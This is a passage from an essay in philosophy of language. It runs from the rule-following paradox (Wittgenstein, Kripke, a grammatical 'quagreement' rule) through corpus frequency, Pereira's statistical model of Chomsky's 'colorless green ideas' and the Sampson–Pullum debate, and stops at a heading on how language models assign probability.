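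Carroll did not explain the joke. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. A common diagnosis is that Achilles keeps writing down a rule for drawing conclusions as if it were one more premise. However many premises he collects, he still has to draw the conclusion. Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), extended the point from logic to every human activity that has rules. Likewise, however many rules about main nouns the learner with the matchbox collects, she still has to write a verb.

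Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the most influential discussion. In section 185, a teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests him on "add 2" up to 1,000. When asked to continue, the pupil writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. The teacher protests, but the pupil thinks he has continued in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally looks from the fingertip towards the wrist when another person points. The teacher could explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil might take the explanation in an unexpected way too. In section 198, Wittgenstein remarks that an interpretation is as unsupported as whatever it interprets.

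By section 201 the difficulty has become a paradox. If any action can be interpreted as following a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, and then the rule requires nothing. Wittgenstein blames the assumption that grasping a rule always means interpreting it. He says there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation" (quoted in Trafford, 2017, *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms*), and that people show it in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

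The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars applied the regress to learning a first language. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), he considered the view that learning a language means learning to obey its rules. A rule is a sentence, so a child would have to understand the language of the rule before obeying it, and would have had to learn that language by obeying rules in yet another. Sellars held that children who conform to the patterns of their language without obeying rules need not be doing so by accident. When a bee dances to show other bees where to find nectar, each movement occurs because of the whole pattern, which natural selection has preserved, although the bee has no conception of the pattern. Training can play a similar role for a child learning a language.

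The argument targets a view that Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), calls "regulism", which holds that every norm is an explicit rule. Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, represents such a rule as "to do X properly, in the context C, apply Y", and points out that a person can apply Y improperly. Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms already implicit in practice. For example, someone who can ride a bicycle can tell good riding from bad by doing it, without a theory of balance. Brandom's own account of these implicit norms relies on how people assess one another, but the regress supports only the weaker claim that some such norms exist.

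### A rule that fits every sentence so far

If stated rules don't entirely determine what is correct, the way people have spoken up to now may not settle the rest, because the same past use can fit more than one rule. Everything Wittgenstein's pupil wrote up to 1,000 fits "add 2", but it also fits "add 2 up to 1,000, and 4 after that".

Saul Kripke developed the difficulty in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

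- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If she meant quus, she should answer 5. All her past answers fit quus as well as plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the answer that matches what she meant.

Pullum regrets that Kripke keeps to this one example and never considers a rule of grammar. Such a rule is easy to construct. Let N be the number of words in the longest English sentence anyone has produced so far. Under a rule called "quagreement", verbs in sentences of N words or fewer take the forms that ordinary agreement requires. In any longer sentence the forms are swapped, so a singular subject such as *the dog* takes *are* and a plural subject such as *the dogs* takes *is*.

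Now somebody writes a sentence of N + 1 words that begins "The dog that chased the cat that chased the rat…" and finally reaches its main verb. Ordinary agreement requires *is asleep*, and quagreement requires *are asleep*. The argument that past use does not settle the matter is short:

1. The record of past use contains only sentences of N words or fewer.
2. Ordinary agreement and quagreement give the same verdict on every sentence of that length.
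3. The record therefore fits both rules equally well.
4. The two rules disagree about the next sentence.
5. So the record alone does not determine which verb is correct there.

Speakers' mistakes don't help to separate the two rules. George W. Bush's "Is our children learning?" is in the record, and it violates both. Quagreement is also only one of many rules that fit the record equally well. A rule could keep or reverse the ordinary verb forms independently at each of the next ten sentence lengths beyond those in the record, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, such rules. Since English has no longest sentence, there are infinitely many.

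The argument also works with short sentences. The word *podcast* appeared in 2004. A rule that reversed agreement for every noun coined after 2003 would have fitted all the English spoken or written up to the end of 2003. In 2004 it would have required "The podcast are good". Nobody said this, and it would have been a mistake, but usage up to 2003 did not by itself make it a mistake.

A linguist can predict with great confidence that the writer of the very long sentence will use *is*. The argument is about what would make *is* correct, so it differs from the ordinary worry that the future may not resemble the past. As Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker remember everything perfectly and have access to all the facts about the speaker's own mind and behaviour.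 Her doubt is about whether there is any fact as to which rule the speaker follows, not about how the speaker could find it out.

Brandom uses the argument against "regularism", the view that norms are simply regularities in what people do, and mistakes are departures from them. He holds that a stretch of behaviour has no single regularity that could serve as the norm. Salis notes that Brandom calls this the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. A regularist wants to say that Bush made a mistake because verbs regularly agree with their subjects. But "verbs agree with their subjects, except when Bush asks about children learning" describes what people have said slightly more accurately, and by that regularity he made no mistake. The regularist has to explain why the ordinary regularity is the standard, and behaviour alone does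 not explain this.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by one

In 1970, W. V. Quine distinguished between behaviour that fits a rule and behaviour that is guided by one. Behaviour fits any rule that truly describes it, but a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. A student who checks her verbs against a school grammar is guided by its agreement rule. Most speakers' agreement fits the rule without being guided by it in Quine's sense, and it has fitted quagreement equally well.

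Linguists usually want to say that tacit rules can also guide speakers, not merely fit their behaviour. Quine was suspicious of this because two different grammars can define exactly the same set of sentences, in which case a speaker's behaviour fits both or neither. He asked what evidence could show that one of them, rather than the other, was in the speaker's head.

*Having Linguistic Rules and Knowing Linguistic Facts* tries to explain tacit guidance using a definition that the moral philosopher Peter Railton develops through examples. Harry, a receptionist, always dresses as the company dress code requires, but only because the clothes suit his taste, so the code doesn't guide him. Fred always validates his bus ticket, and if he forgets, he feels uncomfortable and puts it right. He also has a snack at ten every morning, but when he works through it one day, he merely finds it funny that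 he didn't notice. Railton concludes that a norm guides Fred with the ticket but not with the snack. Roughly, a norm guides people if it regulates their behaviour as a thermostat regulates temperature. They feel that something is wrong when they depart from it and try to correct themselves, even if nobody would punish them and no harm would follow.

Speakers behave like this with rules they have never heard of. In an example from the linguist John Lawler, someone starts to say "That's the book that Bill married the woman who illustrated", notices a problem, and adds *it* at the end. The result is still not good English, but it is better than stopping at *illustrated*. The speaker has partly avoided violating a constraint on relative clauses that few non-linguists could state.

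This is a plausible answer to Quine's suggestion that guidance requires a rule the speaker can state, but it helps less with quagreement. A speaker who winces at "the dogs is" and corrects it has done so only in sentences of N words or fewer, where quagreement would call for the same correction. The claim that ordinary agreement guided her must therefore rest on more than the corrections she has made.

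### What speakers would say

A natural way to go beyond stated rules and past use is to ask what speakers would do. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and English speakers may be disposed to say *is* in a sentence of N + 1 words even if nobody ever produces one. If so, they follow ordinary agreement and not quagreement. This appeal to dispositions is a much stronger position than regularism. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) treats the claim that actual use cannot determine what a symbol means as a familiar lesson, and regards Kripke's rejection of dispositions as the controversial step.

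One of Kripke's objections is that dispositions are finite. Someone who talked day and night for a hundred years at 150 words a minute would say about 7.9 billion words. Nobody has a disposition to choose a verb at the end of a sentence of a hundred billion words, because nobody would live to reach it. The sceptic can therefore redefine quagreement so that it reverses the verb only beyond a hundred billion words. Quagreement then fits everything speakers have said and everything they would say.

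Most people will not care which verb is correct in such a sentence, but speakers' dispositions can be an unreliable guide to grammar in much shorter ones. Speakers accept "The cat the dog bit ran away" with a little effort. They usually reject "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran away", which has only ten words. *Having Linguistic Rules and Knowing Linguistic Facts* offers the hypothesis that this sentence is grammatical but too hard to process. If dispositions to accept and reject sentences were the standard, the speaker's rejection would settle the matter and the hypothesis could not be considered.

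Simon Blackburn replied to Kripke that ordinary dispositions are in a sense infinite too. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before reaching it. Similarly, the correct answer to an enormous sum is the one a person would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. This fits grammar rather well, since people seem to deal with long sentences by repeating what they do with short ones.

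Miller and Sultanescu object in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that "using a procedure" already means following a rule, which is what the dispositions were supposed to explain. They also report Boghossian's answer to the analogy, which is that the glass could still be an ordinary glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person who could finish the enormous sum might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody infers from this that she has the potential to be world champion now.

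Kripke's other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. In an example from the same article, Smith always forgets to carry when he adds, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determined what he meant by "+", he would have meant a function for which 28 is correct. Similarly, a writer may reliably put a plural verb after a singular subject whenever enough plural nouns come between them, as in "The list of names on the backs of the maps are missing." If her dispositions determined which rule she follows, the sentence would be correct by her own rule. But she would probably call it a mistake if someone pointed out the subject.

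One approach is to count only what speakers would do in good conditions. In 2020, Jared Warren proposed a version of this for arithmetic. On his account, a person means addition if, in normal situations, she is stably disposed to give the sum. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if, as she does more problems, the ratio of answers that aren't the sum to answers that are tends towards zero. For grammar, the equivalent might be what a rested writer would do with time to reread.

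Miller and Sultanescu reply that a clear-headed person who gives the sum might mean addition and be right, or might mean some quus-like function and be wrong. Her being sober and rested does not rule out the second possibility. This reply seems a little quick, because on Warren's theory meaning addition consists in having the disposition, so he would deny that the second case is possible. Warren's proposal has more trouble with errors that persist in good conditions. Smith may be sober and still never carry when he adds. To call Smith's answer a mistake, Warren has to say that Smith's conditions are not good enough, and it is hard to say what is wrong with them except that they lead to wrong answers.

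### Simpler and more natural rules

Quagreement looks like a cheat because it contains a pointless exception for long sentences. David Lewis thought this reaction solved Kripke's puzzle. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble one another. Adding is not perfectly natural, but "quadding is worse by a disjunction", because its definition needs an "or" that the definition of adding does not. Quadding is therefore less eligible to be what anyone means. On this view, when use fits several rules, people are following the most natural one.

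A sceptic might answer that quagreement needs an exception only because of the words we happen to have. Suppose a language had the word "squingular" for verb forms that are singular in sentences of N words or fewer and plural in longer ones. Its speakers could state quagreement simply as "singular subjects take squingular verbs", and would need an exception to state ordinary agreement. Lewis can reply that naturalness is a feature of the world, not of anyone's vocabulary, but he then has to say what makes one rule of grammar objectively more natural than another. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both the properties in laws of nature and mathematical functions, and verb agreement seems no easier to cover.

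English agreement is not very natural either, given its exceptions for *I*, "a number of people" and "more than one student". Lewis can accommodate these exceptions because he uses naturalness only to choose among rules that already fit the way people speak. Naturalness works well for ruling out quagreement, which nobody was tempted by, but it helps less where two sensible rules compete. In "Either I or my brother ___ responsible", one rule might make the verb agree with the nearer noun and another with the first. If these rules are equally natural, the tie remains. If one is slightly more natural, Lewis's view seems to imply that it gives the correct answer, although English speakers recognise no correct answer.

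Another objection concerns how speakers know what they mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crispin Wright and Kripke both reject the idea that a person looks for the simplest hypothesis about her past answers to work out what she means by "plus"; she just knows. English speakers don't compare theories before saying "the podcasts are" either. Lewis could say that naturalness helps to determine which rule they follow even if they don't think about it. He would then need to explain why speakers are usually authorities on what they mean if this depends on facts about naturalness that they have never considered.

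### Rules in the brain

A linguist may reply that speakers have a grammar in their brains, and that facts about which grammar they have rule out quagreement. Noam Chomsky replied to Kripke along these lines in *Knowledge of Language* (1986). He treats the claim that Jones follows a certain rule as part of a scientific theory about Jones. Evidence never proves such a theory, but that is true of every science, and the evidence can include other speakers and other languages as well as Jones's past sentences. The theory also distinguishes Jones's competence, the grammar he has, from his performance, which depends on factors such as memory and attention. On this theory, a sentence can accord with his grammar even if he would stumble over it.

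This is a serious reply to the problems of finitude and error. Speakers who reject the sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog can often work it out with a pencil and enough time, so it is reasonable to think they have a general ability that is limited by memory. No comparable evidence suggests that anyone has quagreement in their head.

Kripke had considered a similar proposal about machines. If a calculator gives 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a quadding machine that is working correctly. The engineer who built it can say which, because she knows what she meant it to do. Nobody designed Jones's brain with such an intention. Chomsky can answer that scientists distinguish a working heart from a failing one without consulting a designer, but then someone has to explain what makes the same distinction possible for grammar.

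Pullum also objects that Chomsky has never explained how a state of the brain could count as an inscription of one particular formal system, and that nobody knows how to identify such an inscription. Even if somebody could identify one, its presence would be a biological fact, and Pullum thinks biological facts cannot be right or wrong any more than the movements of tectonic plates can. Suppose that Jones's grammar excludes the sentence about Watergate with an extra *from*, but other mechanisms in his brain let him understand it without noticing the error. Separating competence from performance then describes a conflict between parts of his brain, but it does not explain why the sentence is incorrect or why Jones's failure to notice is an oversight.

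The comparison with tectonic plates may be too strong, since people do say that a heart is working badly. Pullum's worry is easier to defend if one asks about the language variety instead of the individual speaker. Chomsky's theory might show that Jones has an unusual grammar in his head that reverses agreement for new nouns. Jones would then be following his own rule when he says "The podcast are good", but still making a mistake in Standard English.

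Wright replied to Chomsky in 1989, objecting that he turns the question of which rule a person follows into a theoretical one, which leaves it mysterious how people ordinarily know what they mean and intend without any theory. The objection is stronger for "plus" than for syntax. People are usually confident about what they mean by a word, but they have no such knowledge of the constraint on relative clauses in Lawler's example, and Chomsky does not claim that they do. They do know immediately that some sentences are wrong, which Chomsky can explain as an effect of the grammar in their heads. He would still have to explain why this effect counts as knowledge that something is incorrect rather than just a feeling.

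A rule in the brain can also restart the regress. Kripke imagines a person who protests that she has the rule for addition engraved on her mind as on a slate. The sceptic asks how she interprets the engraving. Chomsky can avoid this objection by saying that the grammar operates in the brain without anybody reading it, much as a computer runs a program without looking up how to run it. But if nobody reads the rule, it is less clear in what sense it guides the speaker.

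### Understanding without interpreting

Both arguments start from something open to different interpretations, whether a sentence, a list of past examples or an inscription in the brain. The question is then what determines the right interpretation. John McDowell thinks this question rests on a mistake. He reads Wittgenstein's section 201 as showing that what is in a person's mind does not always need an interpretation before anything can accord or conflict with it. An English speaker who hears "The dogs is hungry" hears a wrong verb, without first hearing neutral noises and then choosing agreement over quagreement.

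This seems right as psychology, and it stops the regress because it denies that every correct application depends on a further rule. But in a 2012 paper Boghossian revived Carroll's problem by arguing that a person who follows a general rule has to infer what it requires in the case at hand. Inferring is itself a way of following rules, so it would require another inference. Wright accepted a similar model of rule-following and concluded that in the most basic cases people are not really guided by anything.

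Miller replies that people with the right training need no inference to get from accepting a rule to applying it. The learner who finally writes "The box of matches is empty" has not added a rule about applying rules. This is probably also the best answer to the Tortoise, although it describes what competent people do without explaining how they can do it.

Underdetermination is harder to answer this way. McDowell and Miller can say that a person with normal training in English understands agreement, and that agreement requires *is* in the sentence of N + 1 words. But the training consisted of finitely many examples and corrections, which fit quagreement too. Miller holds that what makes the result an understanding of agreement is the training and practice themselves, which can't be explained in more basic terms. Barry Stroud goes further and thinks the request for such an explanation makes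 no sense, because it asks for facts that could bring people who understood no language to understand one.

Hannah Ginsborg looks for a middle position, on which a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, without first having a rule to judge them by. A child who continues a series with 12 after 10 may feel that 12 belongs there before she has any idea of adding 2. This is an attractive description of how people hear grammatical sentences. The sceptic can still reply that a finite person finds only finitely many things appropriate, and that quagreement can be made to fit those as well. Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, suggested asking whether a speaker's responses agree with those of her community, instead of looking for the answer in the speaker alone.

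## Why the frequent and the correct come apart

Even if correctness depends on a community of speakers, counting what they say is not a reliable way to find it. A record of past use fits rules that give different results for new cases. In ordinary cases, correct sentences are often more common than mistakes. English speakers say "The dogs are hungry" far more often than "The dogs is hungry". But some mistakes are common, and most correct sentences have never occurred.

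### Common mistakes

People who type fast often write *teh* for *the*. The misspelling probably appears online more often than many correct but obscure words, such as *floccose* (woolly), but nobody thinks this makes it correct. Grammatical mistakes get into print too. In *Chomsky and computationnel linguistics*, a discussion on a linguists' mailing list, one contributor describes how writers who revise a paper by cutting and pasting can leave behind something that just isn't good English. If nobody notices, the mistake can end up in a corpus, a collection of text or transcribed speech that linguists use as a sample of a language.

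Some slips are regular enough that psychologists can produce them in experiments. In *Broken Agreement* (1991), Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller played people the beginning of a sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", and asked them to repeat it and finish the sentence. Speakers sometimes chose the wrong verb form, as in "The key to the cabinets are missing". They did this in about one completion in ten when the first noun was singular and the second plural, but much less often after "The key to the cabinet" or "The keys to the cabinet". Bock and Miller also tested whether errors were more common when the second noun named a living thing, as typical subjects do, or when more words separated the first noun from the verb. Neither made a reliable difference.

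These speakers probably have the ordinary rule and occasionally lose track of it. If their rule were that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, they should say "The keys to the cabinet is missing" just as readily as "The key to the cabinets are missing", and they should not get the verb after "The key to the cabinets" right most of the time.

The less common of two competing forms can also be correct. "Have you a pen?" is now much less common than "Do you have a pen?", but it isn't an error. So although the correct verb was still much more common than the wrong one, we can't assume that the more common form is always the only correct one. A form that speakers use one time in ten may be a mistake or an acceptable alternative, and its frequency alone doesn't show which.

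### Correct sentences that nobody has said

Probably no one had ever used the sentence "My dentist keeps a spare accordion behind the freezer" before now, but readers can tell that it is correct. Its pattern is very common, though, so someone who defends judging correctness by frequency could count patterns and ignore the particular words.

Centre-embedding is a harder case, because the pattern itself is rare. A clause is centre-embedded when words of the outer clause come both before and after it. The sentence "The mouse the cat the dog bit chased ran away" is hard to understand and has two levels of embedding. A grammar that allows one level will allow any number unless it contains a separate limit.

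The linguist Fred Karlsson looked for such sentences in real use. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (2007), he analysed 119 examples with at least two levels of embedding, from English and six other European languages. The deepest examples had three levels and all came from writing. Speech had almost none with more than one level. He found no examples like the sentence about the mouse, in which the mouse is the object of *chased* and the cat is the object of *bit*. Karlsson concluded that unlimited embedding of this kind is not a central feature of language in use.

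That is a reasonable conclusion about use, but it doesn't show that English forbids the missing pattern. "The film that a friend I trust recommended was dull" has the same structure, since the film is the object of *recommended* and the friend is the object of *trust*. Most readers will probably understand it the first time. The sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog seems to be difficult because readers have to keep three similar nouns apart. It is less clear whether a sentence with seven levels is correct, and a corpus is unlikely to help, because speakers would avoid such sentences whether the grammar excluded them or they were too hard to keep in memory.

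### Colorless green ideas

The best-known argument against identifying the correct with the frequent is in Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He asked readers to compare two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither makes sense, but English speakers recognise the first as grammatical and the second as ungrammatical. Chomsky thought it fair to assume that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English conversation or writing. He concluded that any statistical model would treat them as equally "remote" from English and miss the difference that speakers notice.

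He added some evidence that the difference is real. Speakers read the first string aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, but read the second like a series of unrelated words. They also remember the first much more easily. In another of his examples, a speaker has to complete "I saw a fragile ___". She may never have heard *whale* or *of* in that position, but she knows immediately that only *whale* gives a grammatical sentence.

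Chomsky's assumption that neither string had ever occurred in English no longer holds, because his use of them made them famous. Jahn (2002) notes that the first is now standard exercise material in linguistics and cognitive science textbooks. Linguists also keep quoting the reversed version, which is still ungrammatical even though it must by now have occurred more often than nearly any sentence in today's newspapers.

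### Pereira's calculation

Chomsky made his claim about "any statistical model", and this is where it turned out to be vulnerable. The simplest model that takes account of word order uses pairs of words. To estimate the probability that *ideas* follows *green*, one divides the number of times "green ideas" occurs in some training text by the number of times *green* occurs. The probability of a whole string is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probabilities of all the later words, given the word before:

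P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

If even one pair is missing from the training text, its estimate is zero, and so is the product. This model gives both of Chomsky's strings a probability of zero, as he supposed.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that Chomsky's argument depends on the unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever is missing from its training text. A model that does this fits its training text too closely, and Pereira compares it to a curve bent to pass through every point on a graph, which will usually predict the next point badly. Statisticians avoid the problem by smoothing, which takes a little probability from events in the training text and gives it to events that did not occur there. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had worked out one such method, published in 1953.

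The crudest way to smooth a word-pair model is to add one to the count of every possible pair. This removes the zeros but doesn't help with Chomsky's strings. If none of their pairs has occurred, each now has a count of one. In both strings, three of the four pairs begin with *green*, *ideas* and *sleep*. The remaining pair begins with *colorless* in one string and *furiously* in the other, so which string is more probable depends only on how common those two words are. A better model has to make some unseen pairs more probable than others.

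Pereira's model did this by sorting words into 16 classes. A word can belong partly to several classes, and nobody decides in advance what the classes are. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts them so as to make the training text, in this case newspapers, more probable. The probability of a pair is then a sum over the classes:

P(ideas | green) = Σ P(c | green) × P(ideas | c)

Here P(c | green) is the probability that *green* belongs to class c, and P(ideas | c) is the probability that *ideas* follows a word in that class. Suppose there are only two classes, and words in the first usually come before nouns. *Green* belongs to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. The probability of *ideas* is 0.001 after the first class and 0.00001 after the second. The probability of *ideas* after *green* is then (0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.00001), or about 0.0009, even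 if the pair never occurred in the training text.

With the real model, Pereira found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. The advantages at each pair of adjacent words multiply, so an advantage of about 21 to 1 at each of the four pairs would be enough to produce this ratio.

Saul and Pereira, in *Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing*, had tested models of this type on business news, with 78 million words of training text and a vocabulary of 60,000. An unsmoothed word-pair model assigned zero probability to 4.5 per cent of the words in new text from the same source. The class models gave every pair in that text a probability above zero. They also needed far fewer numbers, fewer than 2 million for a model with 16 classes, whereas a full table of word pairs has 3.6 billion entries. With 32 classes,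 the procedure grouped *can*, *could*, *may*, *should*, *will* and *would* together with *to*, which makes grammatical sense because a plain verb can follow any of them.

Pereira's result refutes the claim that every statistical model must rank Chomsky's two strings equally. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) accepts this but argues that Chomsky had a different target, which he described in 1969 as a "narrowly Humean theory of language acquisition". Under that theory, a person's language would contain only the sentences they had been exposed to. On this reading, Chomsky meant that probabilities cannot capture grammatical contrasts without a theory of induction, which explains how a learner gets from observed cases to new ones. Pereira's word classes provide a simple theory of this kind, so he and Chomsky disagree less than it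 seems, although "any statistical model" is a strange way for Chomsky to have made this weaker claim.

The calculation also does not show that correct sentences are probable. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the example "asbestos gallops gallantly", which is grammatical but should have a probability close to zero. Each additional word also usually multiplies a sentence's probability by a number well below one, so a long correct sentence tends to be less probable than a short incorrect one.

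A word-pair model even has trouble with Bock and Miller's example. "The key to the cabinets is missing" and "The key to the cabinets are missing" contain the same pairs as far as *cabinets*. The probability of the next word depends only on *cabinets*, which *are* follows much more often than *is*, so the mistake will almost certainly come out ahead. (Neural language models, which can use much earlier words, are a harder test of the statistical approach.)

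### What a count of zero means

Smoothing gives a probability to something that has never occurred, but a linguist who finds no examples of a construction in a corpus wants to know whether it is incorrect or correct but rare. The table compares three imaginary constructions in a corpus of 10 million words, assuming that each occurrence is independent of the others.

| Construction | How often people use it | Expected examples | Chance of finding none |
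|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common slip | Once in a million words | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| A rare correct construction | Once in 100 million words | 0.1 | About 90% |
| An incorrect construction that nobody uses | Never | 0 | 100% |

The linguist will probably find about ten examples of the slip and none of either the correct construction or the one that English excludes. If she ranks the three by frequency, the slip comes first and the other two tie. A corpus of a billion words would probably contain about ten examples of the correct construction, but also about a thousand of the slip. Some other correct constructions would still be too rare to appear.

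The problem is serious because many words and constructions are rare. In a large corpus, roughly half of the different words typically occur only once. Flickinger's counts for the English Resource Grammar showed a similar long tail for constructions.

A zero count is much more informative when the form had many opportunities to occur. Geoffrey Sampson (2007), in *Grammar Without Grammaticality*, reports that he found no case of *the* following its noun in the 100 million words of the British National Corpus, where *the* occurs about six million times. If speakers put *the* after the noun even once in a million uses, the corpus should contain about six examples, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.25 per cent. This zero is therefore good evidence that English speakers don't say "table the". Children may draw similar conclusions from forms they never hear.

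Another of Sampson's zero counts was less reliable. He searched for questions whose subject contains a clause, such as "Will those who are coming raise their hands?" They were common in writing, but he found none in spontaneous speech. Pullum then produced examples from BBC World Service broadcasts. Sampson accepted at least one of them and admitted that his search technique had been fairly crude.

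### Paths in the grass

Much more radically, Sampson concluded from the rarity of constructions that languages have no real boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. His article appeared in 2007 in a special issue of *Corpus Linguistics and Linguistic Theory*, with six replies, including one from Pullum.

His main evidence came from about 130,000 words of published American English in which linguists had marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. He sorted the 34,914 noun phrases into types by their sequence of parts. The most common type, a single personal pronoun such as *he*, occurred 3,749 times. *The* or *no* followed by a singular noun came next, with 2,605. But 2,904 types occurred only once, and they made up 8.3 per cent of all the noun phrases. By Turing and Good's method, that is also roughly the chance that the next noun phrase in similar text would belong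 to a type the corpus did not contain.

Sampson plotted the share of noun phrases that belong to types of a given frequency or lower. On logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. If the line continued in larger corpora, one noun phrase in 20 would belong to a type that occurs no more than once in a million words, and about one in 160 to a type that occurs no more than once in a billion. A grammar that ignored constructions too rare for anyone to confirm would therefore miss a good deal of ordinary writing.

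The graph had no gap between normal constructions and a scatter of errors. Many of the constructions that appeared only once were ordinary, such as "Fulton County, which receives none of this money". Others were odd, such as "the Thank-Heaven-We're-not-Involved viewpoint, It Doesn't Affect Us!", where half of the quotation comes before the noun and half after it. Sampson says he might not have thought of this arrangement himself, but having seen it, he cannot call it wrong. He had a similar experience with a John Mortimer novel, in which a character says "as I have made it clear to you". Sampson would have left out the *it*, but decided on reflection that his own English had always allowed Mortimer's version.

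New uses appear in the same way. In the 1960s, Sampson could easily have given "Whatever" as an example of a string that is not an English sentence. Later, people began to use it as a scornful one-word reply, and others understood them. He thinks they discovered a possibility already in the language rather than changing the language. He suggests that a language is like a network of paths in open grassland, some wide and some barely visible, with no fences. A grammar is like a road atlas, which has to leave out the faintest paths, and where it stops is arbitrary.

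The argument is quite persuasive as a warning about the asterisks linguists use to mark sentences as ungrammatical. If errors and unusual but correct phrases are equally rare, a grammarian must use something other than frequency to separate them, and linguists have often been too quick to rule things out. In 1974, Haj Ross claimed that English verbs with a prefix cannot take complements such as *that*-clauses, and other linguists built theories to explain this. Sampson found people writing "reaffirmed that" and "overindulge in" within a few seconds of searching Google.

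But the smooth line is weak evidence that the boundary does not exist. In 1998, Christopher Culy answered an earlier version of Sampson's argument by inventing two artificial grammars, one that allowed every string of words and one that excluded some. Both gave roughly straight lines. Sampson objects that the grammar with exclusions fitted less smoothly, though he is willing to accept that Culy could devise one that fitted better. He then argues that linguists had no good reason to believe in the boundary to begin with, which may be a fair challenge but no longer depends on the graph.

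### Pullum's reply

According to Sampson, Pullum opened his reply by writing a long sentence backwards and suggesting that, on Sampson's view, there was nothing odd about it. This is a little unfair, since Sampson does not claim that every string will find a use. Pullum has a better argument in his later work. He says that a grammar defines the difference between properly and improperly structured expressions over an indefinitely large range, including those nobody will ever produce, rather than summarising a finite set of observations. He regards both corpora and speakers' intuitions as fallible evidence for that definition.

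On this view, Sampson's graph is what one should expect. A large record of chess games would also have a long tail, in which some legal moves are rarer than the illegal ones beginners make. Nobody would try to work out the rules of chess by looking for a gap in the frequencies. Sampson could reply that English, unlike chess, has no rule book, so Pullum still has to explain what makes a rare construction correct if its frequency doesn't. Sampson also rejects Pullum's comparison of grammar with systems of norms such as ethics, because he thinks nothing in ethics is correct or incorrect. Pullum disagrees about ethics, and in any case considers it a plain fact that English puts prepositions before their nouns.

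Other contributors took real text seriously but tried to keep a boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Jennifer Foster's *Real bad grammar* points out that real text contains mistakes, so linguists can study ungrammatical sentences without inventing them. Detmar Meurers suggested that a language is more like a set of paths through mountains, where some routes are impossible. Sampson answered that he feels no such obstacle when he speaks. If a linguist tells an outsider that nobody can say "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", the outsider may well reply that he has just said it. This is true, but it only counts against the idea that grammar prevents people from saying things, and on Pullum's account what the outsider said is still ungrammatical.

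Sampson also conceded that violations of agreement are ungrammatical, as are violations of basic word order such as "table the". Pullum took this as a rejection of Sampson's own thesis. Kilgarriff, in *Grammar is to meaning as the law is to good behaviour*, found most of Sampson's case strong but considered these apparently categorical rules a striking exception to it. Sampson replied that much of his thesis remained, because he was mainly denying a boundary between grammatical and ungrammatical in the larger structure of sentences, such as where one clause can go inside another.

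### What would separate the two views

Sampson said it would count against his view if a much larger corpus revealed a gap in frequency between normal constructions and rare deviant ones. He predicted that the line would stay straight, without a gap. That result would not count against Pullum, however, because he has no reason to expect a gap.

It would be more useful to study which constructions people correct after producing them. Researchers could collect rare phrases like the one about the viewpoint, along with suspected mistakes of the same frequency, and record which ones writers change when they revise and which ones speakers correct in mid-sentence. Sampson rejects speakers' intuitions as evidence because they are private, but anybody can observe a correction. If he is right about sentence structure, people should mostly correct unfamiliar arrangements, and stop once they see what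 an arrangement is for. If Pullum is right, they should keep correcting some arrangements whose purpose is obvious, and leave others alone the first time they meet them.

Sampson himself gives a promising example. A volunteer ambulance driver told him that she never had to ask herself, "Am what I doing is worthwhile?" Her meaning is obvious, but she has moved the wrong verb to the front, so the error is in how the clauses fit together. Sampson calls it a mistake. He could say that she merely failed to produce the sentence she intended, "Is what I am doing worthwhile?" But if she would correct herself on hearing a recording, even after hearing the first version a hundred times, she would be treating one arrangement of clauses as right and the other as wrong, whatever their frequencies.

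## What language models trained on text show about grammaticality

Pereira's word-pair model ranked Chomsky's two strings correctly, but it could not connect the verb in "The key to the cabinets is missing" with *key*. A modern language model can, because it estimates the probability of each word from all the words before it. Developers also train these models on far more text than Pereira had. If a sentence's probability is ever a good guide to whether the sentence is grammatical, it should be when these models estimate that probability.

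### How a model assigns a string probability

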